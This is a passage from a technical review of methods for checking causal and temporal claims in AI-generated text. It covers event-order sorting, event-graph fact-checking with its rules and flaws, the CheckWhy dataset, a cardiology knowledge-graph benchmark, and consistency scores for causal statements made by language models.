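| 50 | 0% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.66 |

A tau of 0.88 means that 94% of the pairs of events are in the right order, but the chance of getting every pair right falls quickly as the list grows.

A sorter with this error rate would be too inaccurate to detect subtle lies. A tau of 0.88 corresponds to a shuffle degree of 0.06, and MontageLie's extreme lies have shuffle degrees of 0.05 to 0.15. The sorter could therefore make a correct summary look as disordered as one of these lies, which may help explain DoveScore's score of 57.87 on them. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4.1 sorted events from memory, whereas DoveScore's sorter used a smaller model and is given the text.

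Models that reason before answering do much better. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had several models sort lists of up to 43 US presidents. GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted every list correctly. GPT-4.1 left out at least one name in 42 of 200 trials and added names not on the list in 64, errors that would also disrupt a comparison of two sorted lists. But the order of the presidents is famous, and GPT-4.1 sorted the complete list more accurately than random selections of 20. Some of the success may come from reciting a memorised list, which would not help with the events of an unfamiliar story.

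Eirew and colleagues had GPT-5.2 build a timeline of each disaster report, find evidence for each event in the query, and then judge whether the order in the report matched the order in the query. To test whether the model was sensitive to order, they moved one event in each of 25 queries and had it rejudge 70 reports it had previously accepted. It reversed its verdict in 86% of cases, and most of the others involved an unclear order, which the instructions told it to accept.

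Two of the researchers also judged 50 pairs of queries and reports, half of which the model had rejected only because of the order of events. Each researcher agreed with the model at a kappa of 0.80, nearly as high as their agreement with each other (0.83). A strong model can therefore check event order well when explicitly prompted to. However, the queries averaged only six events and the reports about 500 words, so the result may not hold for a summary of a whole novel.

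## Checking causal claims against evidence with event graphs

DoveScore can give Output B full marks because its events are in the right order. To catch the false cause, a checker has to compare the causal claims in the output with those in the evidence. It can do this by drawing both as event graphs and comparing the arrows.

### The procedure, run on the pump note

The check has four steps:

1. *Extraction.* A model lists the causal claims in the output and in the evidence. Each becomes a triple, made up of an event, a relation and a second event.
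2. *Matching.* The program decides which events in the two lists are the same, even if the wording differs.
3. *Comparison.* For each arrow in the output, the program looks for an arrow, or a chain of arrows, between the same two events in the evidence.
4. *Report.* The program marks the claim as supported or contradicted, or returns no verdict.

Output B contains one triple, (valve closure, causes, overflow). The pump note contains two, (pump failure, causes, valve closure) and (pump failure, causes, overflow). Both events in the output's triple match events in the note, but no arrow or chain of arrows leads from the valve closure to the overflow, so the note doesn't support the claim.

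Most events have several causes, so evidence that the pump failure caused the overflow does not rule out a contribution from the valve. The note contradicts the claim only if the tester assumes that it lists every cause. That assumption is reasonable for an incident note written to explain an accident, but not for a news story that mentions one cause in passing.

For a claim that X caused Y, the possible results are:

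| What the evidence contains | Verdict |
|---|---|
| X → Y | supported |
| X → Z → Y | supported, if causation carries through a chain |
| X prevented Y | contradicted |
| Y → X | contradicted, if X and Y are single events |
| Z → Y, with no path from X | no verdict, or contradicted if the evidence lists every cause |
| no arrow to Y | no verdict |

A tester can also turn the comparison into a score. If $G_o$ is the set of arrows in the output and $G_s$ the set in the source text, precision $P$ is the share of the output's arrows that the source contains, and recall $R$ is the share of the source's arrows that the output contains:

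$$P=\frac{|G_o\cap G_s|}{|G_o|},\qquad R=\frac{|G_o\cap G_s|}{|G_s|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Output B has a precision of 0 out of 1 and a recall of 0 out of 2. Adding correct details would raise a fact-by-fact score but change neither figure, because the details are not arrows. Output A states no cause, so its precision is undefined, and only its recall, also 0 out of 2, shows that something is missing. The check cannot detect a cause that readers infer from the order of the sentences.

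### Four relations instead of one

A single "causes" relation is too crude for many claims. Suppose the claim is that a vaccine prevented an infection, and the evidence describes how the vaccine triggered an immune response that blocked the virus. The two agree, but a program whose only relation is "causes" cannot connect them. Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) use this example in *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* to argue for a richer set of relations. An earlier workshop paper on fact verification, by Tan, Desai and Sengamedu (2024), combined causal graphs with language models and used counterfactual reasoning, which considers what would have happened without the cause. According to Rebboud and colleagues, that work and similar systems were limited to direct causation.

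Their own system uses four relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| cause | one event brings about another | an earthquake causes deaths |
| prevent | one event is the reason another does not happen | an immune response prevents infection |
| intend | an action aims at a result, whether or not it succeeds | a marketing strategy is meant to boost sales |
| enable | a condition helps to make an event possible | internet access enables students to take online courses |

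The distinctions matter for the accuracy of summaries. If a company launched a campaign to boost sales, writing that the campaign boosted sales turns an intention into a cause. But the labels can be hard to apply. Rebboud and colleagues illustrate "prevent" with a sentence about the Boy Scouts of America committing to act against racial injustice, though that commitment looks closer to an intention.

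The extraction model, REBEL, was trained on 2,696 annotated news sentences. It reached an F1 of 0.82 on its own test sentences, and it identified the first event in a triple (0.89) better than the second (0.75).

Matching uses SentenceBERT, a program that converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two events count as similar if their similarity score is above 0.54. The events alone are often too short to compare. For example, "ending" (a career) and "retire" score only 0.24 alone, but 0.67 with their source sentences added.

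Adding the sentences could also produce false matches. The false claim in Output B is "The closed valve caused the tank to overflow", and the note contains "The tank overflowed because the pump had failed". Both sentences are about the same overflow, so comparing them in full makes "closed valve" and "pump had failed" look more alike. If that pair passed the threshold, the program would count the false cause as a match for the true one.

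Opposites are another difficulty, because "morale rose" and "morale fell" share most of their meaning and get a high similarity score. Rebboud and colleagues therefore add a model that classifies sentiment as positive or negative. Two texts count as opposites if they are similar but differ in sentiment. On five pairs of contradictory statements, the sentiment model was right 80% of the time when it received the full triples and 50% when it received only the events.

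Five pairs are too few to establish that the method works, and sentiment is a doubtful substitute for logical opposition. "The valve opened" and "The valve closed" are opposites, but neither is positive or negative in sentiment. In the paper's main example, a claim links strict dress codes to lower morale, and the evidence links relaxed dress codes to higher job satisfaction. The triples are opposite in sentiment, but the statements support each other because both the cause and the effect are reversed.

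The system also needs links between events in the claim and events in the evidence, which neither text states. Rebboud and colleagues tried two ways to find them. In the first, they prompted Phi-3-medium, a small language model, for the relation between two events, and it was right in 33 of 40 samples. The second was a classifier trained on ATOMIC, a database of common-sense relations. ATOMIC had no examples of preventing or enabling, so another language model generated them. In a manual check of 100 generated examples of each relation, about 97% of the "prevent" examples and 76% of the "enable" examples were accurate. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.98 on "enable", but probably in part by reproducing wrong labels.

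### The four rules

Rules then determine a verdict from the arrows. In the paper's notation, the claim has an arrow from A to B and the evidence has an arrow from C to D.

In *logical alignment*, the evidence supports the claim because both contain the same relation between matching events. A causal link can take the place of a match. For example, one claim is that the sumo wrestler Toyozakura Toshiaki's match-fixing ended his career in 2011. The graph extracted from the evidence has an arrow from an investigation to his retirement. The system matches "retire" with "ending" and adds a causal link from the match-fixing to the investigation. The resulting chain, match-fixing → investigation → retirement, supports the claim.

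*Logical misalignment* means that the claim and the evidence contain the same events but opposite relations, such as "cause" and "prevent". For example, the claim is that daily exercise causes muscle fatigue, while the evidence is that daily low-intensity exercise activates recovery mechanisms that prevent chronic fatigue. The system combines the two steps in the evidence into "exercise prevents fatigue" and treats the claim as refuted.

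The third rule's name, *causal loop*, is confusing because the term normally means a cycle, which is impossible among single events. Rebboud and colleagues use it for a chain that supports the claim. If the claim is that poor infrastructure causes economic decline, the chain runs from poor infrastructure to transport inefficiencies, then to supply-chain disruptions, and then to economic decline. On a diagram, the chain and the claim's own arrow enclose a shape, but both lead from poor infrastructure to economic decline, and no arrow leads back.

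The program labels a claim *cherry-picking* when pieces of evidence for it conflict. It looks for two triples with the same relation that match in either the first or the second event, while their other events are dissimilar or opposite. In one example, mass testing for the coronavirus helps to trace contacts but also keeps people off work unnecessarily.

This last pattern is too broad, because one event can have two effects without any inconsistency. If a tester supplied the two causal sentences of the pump note as separate pieces of evidence, they would match the pattern. Both have the relation "cause" and the pump failure as the first event, and their second events, a valve closure and an overflow, are dissimilar.

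The rules also handle Output B badly. Event A is the valve closure, events B and D are both the overflow, and event C is the pump failure. The verdict depends on the added link between the valve closure and the pump failure. If the relation model finds no link, no rule for support or refutation applies. If it labels the link "cause", the chain is complete and the system marks the false claim as supported. That label is plausible, since running a pump against a closed valve can damage the pump. In the note, the arrow runs from the pump failure to the valve closure, but none of the four rules checks for a reversed arrow.

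### Whether causation carries through a chain

Alignment through a chain, the "loop" rule and the exercise example all depend on causation being *transitive*, meaning that if A causes C and C causes B, then A causes B. Rebboud and colleagues adopt this as the common view and acknowledge in a footnote that philosophers still debate it. It holds for many ordinary chains, such as the one in which the blown fuse causes the pump failure, which causes the overflow.

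The rule that Rebboud and colleagues apply to the vaccine fails in other cases. Suppose that the pump fails on another day and sets off an alarm. The operator hears it and shuts off the inflow before the tank overflows. The pump failure causes the operator to act, and the operator's action prevents the overflow. By the rule, the pump failure prevents the overflow, even though it put the tank in danger of overflowing.

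Changing each cause in turn shows where the chain fails. If the pump had not failed, the operator would not have shut off the inflow. If the operator had not shut it off, the tank would have overflowed, so both steps pass the test. But the tank would not have overflowed if the pump had kept running either, so the claim that the pump failure prevented an overflow fails the test.

A defender of transitivity can reply that the pump failure was a cause of the safe outcome. On this view, "the pump failure prevented the overflow" is true but misleading, because people usually mention a cause only when it made a difference. This reply preserves transitivity but is of little help to a fact-checker, who would have to approve a report that credits the pump failure with preventing the overflow.

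Another reply is that the second arrow is incomplete. The operator's action prevented an overflow that the failed pump would have caused, so the arrow holds only if the pump has failed. Stating such conditions would block the bad inference, but a triple of event, relation and event cannot record them. When checking texts, a checker should therefore treat a chain as provisional support and test whether the last event would have been different without the first before accepting it.

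Rebboud and colleagues make the related assumption that two "prevent" arrows in a row form a double negation, equivalent to "cause". Suppose a vaccine prevents a worker from catching flu, and flu would have prevented the worker from travelling. Under this rule, the vaccine caused the trip. But a healthy worker still needs a ticket to travel, so the vaccine at most enabled the trip.

But some events that prevent a preventer are clearly causes. If someone cuts a car's brake line, the cut prevents the brakes from working, and working brakes would have prevented the crash. Almost everyone would say that the cut caused the crash. The car was already heading for the wall, so the crash needed nothing else. Two "prevent" arrows justify "cause" if the effect happened and its other conditions were already in place. When the evidence doesn't cover those conditions, the system's existing "enable" relation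 is the safer conclusion.

The misalignment rule has a similar limit. Although a single event cannot both cause and prevent the same outcome, a *kind* of event can. Some contraceptive pills directly raise the risk of blood clots but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, which carries a higher risk. Evidence for one effect does not refute the other. Many claims fact-checkers handle are about kinds, such as exercise or vaccination, so the rule may flag two true statements as contradictory.

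### Scores, failures and the value of an explanation

Rebboud and colleagues tested the system on two public datasets. AVeriTeC contains real-world claims with evidence in the form of questions and answers, and FEVEROUS has claims with evidence from Wikipedia. The researchers removed claims in which they found no causal relation and claims labelled as having too little evidence, which left 1,759 claims from AVeriTeC and 1,183 from FEVEROUS.

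They also built a set of cases that suited the rules by searching a sample of 765 AVeriTeC claims for claim-evidence pairs to which at least one rule should apply. Only 60 claims (about 8%) qualified, yielding 86 pairs.

The ranges in this table cover the two ways of finding links between claim and evidence:

| Test set | Strict F1 | Tolerant F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 86 hand-picked pairs | 0.48–0.50 | – |
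| AVeriTeC | 0.27–0.29 | 0.40–0.43 |
| FEVEROUS | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Strict scoring counts every case without a verdict as a miss. Tolerant scoring measures how often the system gives a verdict and how often those verdicts are right. The system gave a verdict in only 35% to 37% of cases on AVeriTeC and in 62% on FEVEROUS.

GPT-4o mini scored 0.67 on the hand-picked pairs when it simply read each claim with all its evidence. Rebboud and colleagues point out that the model may have seen similar examples in training. But the pairs were chosen to suit the rules, which should have given the rule-based system an advantage.

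The verdicts that the system did give were often wrong. Its precision, defined as the share of its verdicts that were correct, was between 0.47 and 0.54 on the two public datasets. Answering "refuted" to every AVeriTeC claim and "supported" to every FEVEROUS claim would be right about 60% of the time on both. The comparison is only a rough one because the published figures do not fully fit their definitions. For example, a system that answers 62% of FEVEROUS cases and gets about half of those right cannot have a strict recall of 0.44. Some of the figures may be averages over the possible labels.

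Many of the failures on the hand-picked pairs began with extraction. Some extracted events were too abbreviated or lacked essential words, which made the later similarity and sentiment scores unreliable. The system also had trouble with negation. It could not relate a claim that drinking water is meant to protect against Covid to evidence that being hydrated "does not cause" a coronavirus infection. That would require working out how protection, infection and "does not cause" relate to each other.

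The system also had no information about categories. One claim was that 5G causes infertility, and the evidence was that non-ionizing radiation does not. The evidence refutes the claim because 5G signals are a type of non-ionizing radiation, but the system had no information linking the two. Rebboud and colleagues propose adding a database of categories, which would have to be applied carefully to positive claims. If no non-ionizing radiation causes infertility, then 5G doesn't either, but if some non-ionizing radiation can burn skin, it doesn't follow that 5G can.

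Despite the low scores, Rebboud and colleagues reasonably argue that the system is mainly valuable for explaining verdicts, and that it could complement a more accurate model whose reasoning is hidden. If the system supported Output B, its chain would include the step "valve closure caused pump failure", and an engineer could see at once that the note has this backwards. A language model can also write an explanation, but it may not describe how the model reached its verdict, whereas the rule-based system uses the chain to produce the verdict.

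However, neural networks still produce the individual arrows without any explanation. The system also returned nothing for most claims in AVeriTeC, so its explanations cannot help with those. The study did not test whether people make better decisions with these explanations, or whether the explanations are sound when the verdicts are right. A convincing chain could make readers trust a wrong verdict more.

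### CheckWhy and the steps between cause and effect

The sumo and infrastructure examples both needed a step that the evidence did not state. *CheckWhy* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) includes the steps in the evidence. Its 19,596 items each pair a causal claim with evidence that supports it, refutes it or is insufficient.

One example from Si and colleagues is the claim that a military crisis forced the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius to reduce the silver in the denarius, a coin. The evidence gives the steps between the two. A military crisis requires more spending and disrupts trade, which leads to a financial crisis. The empire responds by issuing more currency, which it can do by using less silver in each coin. An *argument structure* arranges these statements as a tree, with arrows from the starting statements through intermediate conclusions to the claim.

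These arrows mean "is a reason to accept", which is broader than "caused". The Roman example includes a statement that Roman law safeguarded the right to mint money, which is a background condition, not an event. Si and colleagues analysed the reasoning steps in 50 items and classed only 36.1% as one event causing another. The rest drew on properties of things, general rules, repeated observations or a sequence of facts. A graph of only events and causes could not represent most of them.

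GPT-4 wrote the claims, evidence and argument structures, starting from cause-and-effect pairs in WikiWhy, an older dataset. To refute a claim, it invented the opposite effect, then reasoned from the cause to that effect. Human annotators edited the results and removed poor items. Every claim appears once with each of the three labels, so a model cannot do well by recognising true claims. The refuting evidence may be historically false, so the dataset tests whether a model follows the evidence it is given, and less directly tests fact-checking in practice.

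On the full three-label task, with only the starting statements and some irrelevant ones as distractions, a trained BERT model was right 73.3% of the time and GPT-4 49.6%. Chance is 33%. The next table leaves out the items with insufficient evidence, so chance is 50%. Transformer-XH and CodeT5+ are small models trained on the dataset, and GPT-4 received only prompts. The figures are accuracy in percent:

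| What the model received | Transformer-XH | CodeT5+ | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting statements | 78.9 | 65.6 | 62.5 |
| The argument structure | 90.4 | 79.3 | 72.8 |
| All the statements, to connect itself | – | 86.6 | 72.5 |
| Starting statements, to build the structure itself | – | 72.6 | 57.0 |

Every model improved at checking causal claims when it received an argument structure, and Si and colleagues conclude that these structures are important for the task. But GPT-4 did almost as well with all the statements and no arrows between them, and CodeT5+ did better without the arrows, so most of the benefit seems to come from the intermediate statements. The arrows may add little if a model can infer them.

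GPT-4's low scores are also hard to interpret. Si and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's knowledge may have conflicted with the invented evidence. The small models had thousands of training examples from the same process and could have learned its patterns. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a model can do this task in late 2026.

Results are much stronger in a newer SemEval contest on a related task, abductive event reasoning, which involves inferring the likely causes of an event. Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) won it with an accuracy of 0.95. Their system retrieves evidence through a graph, has a language model reason about the causes, and then makes the answers consistent. They analysed the errors of 14 models from seven families and found three shared biases. The models left out parts of causal chains, favoured the most immediate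 cause, and favoured salient causes. A checker that uses such a model to extract arrows may inherit these biases. In Output B, the false cause is the last event before the overflow, and a checker that favours immediate causes would miss this kind of mistake.

CheckWhy also shows that a low match with one reference graph is weak evidence that an explanation is wrong. Three graduate students assessed the structures that models had built for 50 items. When GPT-4 had only the starting statements, the students judged 57.8% of its structures logically coherent, but its exact-match score against the reference arrows was 1.4%. Different wording explains part of the gap, and two valid explanations can also divide the same path into different steps.

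### Scoring against a curated graph

Much of the trouble so far comes from extracting and matching events in free text. *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (Mumtaz, Noor and Ahmed, 2026) avoids this by giving every causal claim an identifier. Its graph covers treatments for heart and circulatory disease, with 117 entities and 257 claims. Two medical annotators reviewed the entities. A model under test picks a treatment for a patient and lists the identifiers of the claims that justify the choice. A program then compares this list with the expected one.

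In the paper's worked example, a patient with high blood pressure needs a first treatment. The expected answer is an ACE inhibitor, with a causal path of four claims. The drug acts on an enzyme, the enzyme is part of a hormone system that regulates blood pressure, the drug's effect on this system lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure reduces the risk of events such as heart attacks. The model's answer contains three of the four claims and leaves out the hormone system. Its precision is 3/3 and its recall is 3/4, so its F1 is 0.857. FActScore does not penalise such omissions.

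The model's output also includes the causal claim that the drug lowers LDL cholesterol, which the graph does not support. This claim counts toward a separate score, the unsupported claim rate (1 of 4 claims), but not toward causal precision. If it counted toward both, precision would be 3/4 and F1 would fall to 0.75.

Mumtaz and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 80 scenarios in four versions, with different amounts and types of information from the graph, and scored 313 responses:

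| Information from the graph | Expected treatment | Causal F1 | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | undefined | undefined |
| Facts and evidence, without the causal path | 87.3% | 0.579 | 25.9% |
| The causal path | 80.8% | 0.808 | 19.2% |
| Both | 88.6% | 0.838 | 11.4% |

Without the graph, the model chose the expected treatment most often. It had no identifiers to cite, so its causal F1 is undefined. This means the method could not measure the model's causal reasoning, not that the reasoning was poor.

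The high causal scores also call for caution because the prompts with the causal path contained the identifiers that the program searched for. With the path alone, precision, recall and F1 were all 0.808, the same as the share of correct treatments, as would be expected if the model copied the whole path whenever it chose the right treatment. The score may therefore mostly reflect whether the model selected the right path from the prompt.

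The lower treatment accuracy with the graph has a partly harmless explanation. One of the eight scenario categories had too little evidence for a confident choice. With information from the graph, the model identified the lack of evidence every time but never gave the treatment that the scoring expected. The published rates imply that with the fullest information it got all 70 other scenarios right.

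Mumtaz and colleagues present the work as a pilot of the scoring method and draw no conclusions about clinical use. The method works for answers in a fixed format about subjects that already have a graph. An ordinary medical summary contains no identifiers, so checking it would again require the extraction and matching steps. A claim missing from a graph of 257 may also be true.

Larger graphs cover more, but their causal links are less reliable. *Causals* (2026) is an open graph of news events with 369,184 nodes and 1,272,418 connections, including causal claims attributed to their sources. An attributed claim shows that someone said one event caused another, but doesn't establish that they were right.

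A larger graph also makes it riskier to assume that causation is transitive. *Causals* reports that the number of events a search can reach grows rapidly and unevenly as the search follows more connections. In a graph this large, a search that allows enough steps could connect many unrelated events. A checker that accepted any chain of causes as support would then approve more false claims as the graph grew, unless it limited chain length or tested whether the first event made a difference to the last.

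## Checking a set of causal claims against one another

Some causal claims can't be checked against evidence because no suitable evidence exists. For example, nobody can randomly assign literacy rates to countries to see how life expectancy responds. A tester can still check whether a set of causal claims could all be true together. If not, at least one is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. Claims that pass the check may still all be wrong.

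*Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) develops two checks of this kind, one for claims such as "X affects Y" and one for claims that also give a number. Both apply to variables, whose values differ from case to case, not to single events like those in the pump note.

Both also depend on *confounding*. Two variables are confounded if they are correlated for some reason other than one affecting the other, usually a shared cause. Suppose an engineer records the yearly numbers of pump failures, valve closures and overflows at many sites. If failures cause both closures and overflows, sites with more closures will also have more overflows, even if closures never cause overflows.

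### Self-compatibility

Checking causal claims against one another comes from work on causal discovery algorithms, which infer a causal graph from a table of data. These algorithms are hard to evaluate because the true graph is rarely known. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, ran the same algorithm on different subsets of the variables and compared the graphs. In their main example, an algorithm infers that X affects Y when the data include a third variable, and that Y affects X when that variable is replaced with another, so at least one of the results must be wrong. Ordinary cross-validation would not reveal the contradiction, because it splits the cases and keeps all the variables.

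On 100 simulated datasets, the amount of inconsistency had a correlation of 0.52 with the number of errors in the algorithm's graph, after adjusting for the number of arrows in the true graph. When Faller and colleagues used consistency to choose between two settings of the algorithm, the chosen setting was at least as good as the other on 72% of the datasets. They could not say how much inconsistency is too much.

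Their method tests the algorithm, not a particular graph. An algorithm can find the true graph for the full set of variables and still contradict itself on a subset. *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025) points out that this is still a reason to trust the algorithm less. *From Guess2Graph* (2025) uses the same idea to rate experts. A perfect expert would never be inconsistent, but the check takes many queries and measures general reliability, not the quality of specific claims. A later alternative, *Cross-validating causal discovery via Leave-One-Variable-Out* (2024), tests predictions about omitted variables. Its scores correlate with self-compatibility but do not always agree with it.

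Jahn and Janzing test the claims themselves, whether they come from a person or a language model. Their test requires one statement for every pair of variables.

### Three conditions for claims without numbers

Each statement specifies whether one variable affects the other, in which direction, and whether the pair is confounded. In the *statement graph*, an arrow shows an effect, direct or indirect, and a two-headed arrow shows confounding. Jahn and Janzing give three conditions for a consistent list:

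1. *There are no cycles.* If A affects B and B affects C, then C cannot affect A.
2. *Every indirect effect is also listed as an effect.* If A affects B and B affects C, the list must include the claim that A affects C.
3. *Every implied confounding is also stated.* If A affects both B and C, the list must include confounding between B and C. The same applies if A is confounded with B and affects C.

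The *incompatibility score* is the smallest number of edits that makes the list meet all three conditions. Each edit adds or removes one arrow or two-headed arrow. If $d$ counts the edits between the statement graph $\mathcal G$ and a consistent graph $\mathcal G^*$,

$$\text{incomp}(\mathcal G)=\min_{\mathcal G^*} d(\mathcal G,\mathcal G^*)$$

Suppose a model makes these claims about the engineer's three variables:

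| Pair | Effect | Confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Failures and closures | failures → closures | no |
| Failures and overflows | failures → overflows | no |
| Closures and overflows | none | no |

The list has no cycles and no missing indirect effects, but it breaks the third condition. Failures affect both closures and overflows, so the list should also include the claim that closures and overflows are confounded. Adding that claim takes one edit, so the score is 1. Removing either arrow from failures would also take one edit, so the score doesn't identify the faulty claim.

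A list with a low score can also contain several errors. Suppose a list correctly says that A affects B, B affects C, and C affects D, but wrongly denies the indirect effects of A on C, B on D, and A on D. Removing the arrow from B to C makes the list consistent, so the score is 1 even though three claims are wrong.

The third condition is too strict in one common case. Suppose failures lead to overflows only because operators respond by closing valves. A correct list then has three arrows (failures → closures, closures → overflows and failures → overflows) and no confounding, because closures account for the whole link between failures and overflows. But because failures affect both closures and overflows, the third condition requires confounding between those two, so the correct list scores 1. Jahn and Janzing's proof joins the routes behind the arrows into one path, but here that path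 passes through closures twice, so it is not valid. A shared cause confounds closures and overflows only if it affects overflows by a route that avoids closures.

### Faithfulness

The graph conditions also assume *faithfulness*, which means that variables are independent in the data only when the causal graph requires it, and never because effects happen to cancel. Suppose that rain raises the water level in a tank but also opens a drain that lowers the level by the same amount. Rain affects the drain and the drain affects the level, but rain has no overall effect on the level. A list that states all this correctly would break the second condition. (For single events, chains can fail in other ways, as the dispute over transitivity showed.)

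Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, call faithfulness untestable. It holds for almost all parameter values in many standard models, but mechanistic relationships between variables can naturally violate it. They give an example with three variables:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad X_2=X_1+N_2,\qquad X_3=2X_1-X_2+N_3$$

The $N$ terms are independent noise with a variance of 1. The effect of $X_2$ on $X_3$ contributes −2 to their covariance, and their shared cause $X_1$ contributes +2, so $X_2$ and $X_3$ are uncorrelated despite the arrow between them. If the noise is normally distributed, they are also independent, which violates faithfulness.

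Faller and colleagues criticise discovery algorithms for relying on faithfulness, but they acknowledge that their own graph comparison relies on a similar assumption.

### Why the score is hard to compute

Repairing one violation can create another. Adding an arrow can complete a chain that requires further arrows, and removing one may take away the indirect effect that a different chain requires. Seven variables form 21 pairs. Each pair has three options for the effect and two for confounding, which gives $6^{21}$ possible lists, or about 22 quadrillion.

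Finding the exact score is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of variables. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. A large number of possibilities is not enough to show that a problem is hard, because a clever method might avoid most of them. Jahn and Janzing prove that this one is hard by adding every possible two-headed arrow to a graph without cycles. The third condition is then always met, so the remaining task is to find the fewest edits that make every indirect effect explicit, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

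Low scores are easier to confirm. Seven variables allow 63 possible edits, which form about 600,000 sets of four, few enough for a computer to try them all. The number grows quickly with the size of the set, so Jahn and Janzing use an approximate method:

1. *Remove cycles.* The program puts the variables in order. It places a variable with no incoming arrows as early as possible and one with no outgoing arrows as late as possible. If there is neither, it picks the variable with the largest surplus of outgoing over incoming arrows and places it early. It then deletes every arrow that points backwards.
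2. *Complete the indirect effects.* The program deletes arrows one at a time, as long as each deletion saves more additions than it costs. It then adds the arrows that are still missing.
3. *Complete the confounding.* It leaves the ordinary arrows alone and repeats the procedure for the two-headed ones.

The total number of edits is never lower than the exact score, so a total of zero means the exact score is also zero. For the claims about the three site variables, the program makes no edits in the first two steps and adds one two-headed arrow in the third, which gives the correct score of 1.

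### Claims with numbers

The second check uses a *linear model*, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise:

$$X_j=\sum_{i<j} g_{ij}X_i+N_j$$

The weight $g_{ij}$ is the direct effect of $X_i$ on $X_j$. The noise terms may be correlated, which represents hidden shared causes. A claim gives the *total* effect $\alpha_{ij}$, which also includes effects that pass through other variables. If the variables are standardised, $\alpha_{ij}=0.5$ means raising $X_i$ by one standard deviation raises $X_j$ by half a standard deviation.

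Claims of this kind can almost never contradict one another. Jahn and Janzing prove that any complete list of them whose arrows follow a single order fits exactly one linear model, whatever the numbers are. They therefore ask whether that model is plausible. The claimed effect between two variables may not explain all of their correlation when the pair is considered alone. The full model should leave less unexplained, because it includes more variables, some of which may be shared causes. Jahn and Janzing's *confounding postulate* is that the full model should not contain more confounding than the separate pairs do.

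Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the correlation between two variables. Let $B_{ij}$ be the part of it that the model attributes to shared causes among the listed variables, through what researchers call *back-door paths*. For standardised variables, the *compatibility score* is

$$\text{comp}=\sum_{i<j}\Big[(\rho_{ij}-\alpha_{ij})^2-(\rho_{ij}-\alpha_{ij}-B_{ij})^2\Big]$$

The first square measures the confounding in the pair alone, and the second measures what is left in the full model.

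In Jahn and Janzing's example, each pair of three variables has a correlation of 0.5, and the claimed effects $X_1\to X_2$, $X_1\to X_3$ and $X_2\to X_3$ are also all 0.5. Each effect explains the whole correlation of its pair, so each pair taken separately has zero confounding.

In the full model, $X_1$ also affects $X_3$ through $X_2$. This indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves a direct effect of 0.25. $X_1$ is then a shared cause of $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the back-door path $X_2\leftarrow X_1\to X_3$ contributes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to their correlation. The claimed effect of 0.5 and the path together give 0.625, but the actual correlation is 0.5. A hidden cause would have to contribute exactly −0.125 to make up the difference. The score is

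$$\text{comp}=0-(-0.125)^2\approx-0.0156$$

We can change the claimed effect of $X_2$ on $X_3$ and leave everything else the same:

| Claimed effect of $X_2$ on $X_3$ | Back-door path | Unexplained in the pair | Unexplained in the full model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.016 |
| 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | +0.028 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.188 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | +1.25 |

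With an effect of one third, the model requires no hidden cause. But the score is much higher for an effect of −1, which requires a very large hidden influence to turn a strong negative effect into a positive correlation. A positive score therefore does not show that a list is accurate, and a higher score does not mean that a list is more accurate.

A negative score is evidence against a list because correct claims rarely produce one. If the claims are true and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the contribution of hidden causes, then $\rho_{ij}-\alpha_{ij}=B_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$, and the score becomes

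$$\text{comp}=\sum_{i<j}\left(B_{ij}^2+2B_{ij}\varepsilon_{ij}\right)$$

The first term is never negative. A pair lowers the score only if the hidden causes work against the back-door path and are more than half as strong as that path. Some pairs can do this, but they would outweigh all the others only by an odd coincidence. Jahn and Janzing prove that the expected score of true claims is positive if the direct effects average zero and are independent of one another and of the noise. This check does not assume faithfulness, but it does assume that cancellation is not widespread. That assumption is doubtful for systems built to compensate for disturbances, such as the tank with the drain.

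The score is well suited to catching lists that treat all correlation as causation. If every claimed effect equals the correlation, the first square is zero for every pair, so the total is zero or less, as in the example with 0.5 throughout.

### Simulations and tests of language models

Jahn and Janzing first tested the scores on simulated systems, for which the true effects are known. They began with lists of correct numerical claims and added random errors of increasing size, using 50 systems and 20 sets of errors for each data point. Most of the correct lists had a positive score, and the share of lists with a positive score fell steadily as the errors grew. The number of hidden variables made little difference, but the check worked better with more observed variables and more arrows, because both create more back-door paths. Fewer than 100 data samples were enough to give the score the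 right sign in over 90% of cases.

For claims without numbers, the average incompatibility score rose with the number of planted errors. It matched that number fairly closely for small or sparse graphs and was too high for large, dense ones. Jahn and Janzing attribute the overestimate to the approximate method. The overly strict third condition may also contribute, since lists without errors can violate it.

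They then tested ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, two open models from OpenAI and two sizes of Gemma 3. The data covered 179 countries and came from Gapminder, a collection of national statistics. The seven variables were population density, literacy, daily income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. Each model received descriptions of the variables and a table of their correlations, chose a causal order, and estimated the effect for each of the 21 pairs.

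Many of the models had negative average scores over 15 runs, which is evidence that their claims were wrong. More capable models tended to score higher. Random numbers with the same spread as the models' answers scored above zero, but this doesn't make them more accurate. In the three-variable example, even claiming that $X_2$ has no effect on $X_3$ scores better than claiming an effect of 0.5. Because the models could see the correlations, some may have kept their estimates too close to them, which would lower their scores. For example, population density and income have a correlation of 0.71, which Jahn and Janzing attribute largely to confounding.

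The ranking of models may also depend on which variables are used. In a January 2026 preprint of the paper, Jahn and Janzing used a different set of five Gapminder variables, including fertility and child mortality. A small Gemma model scored highest on that set.

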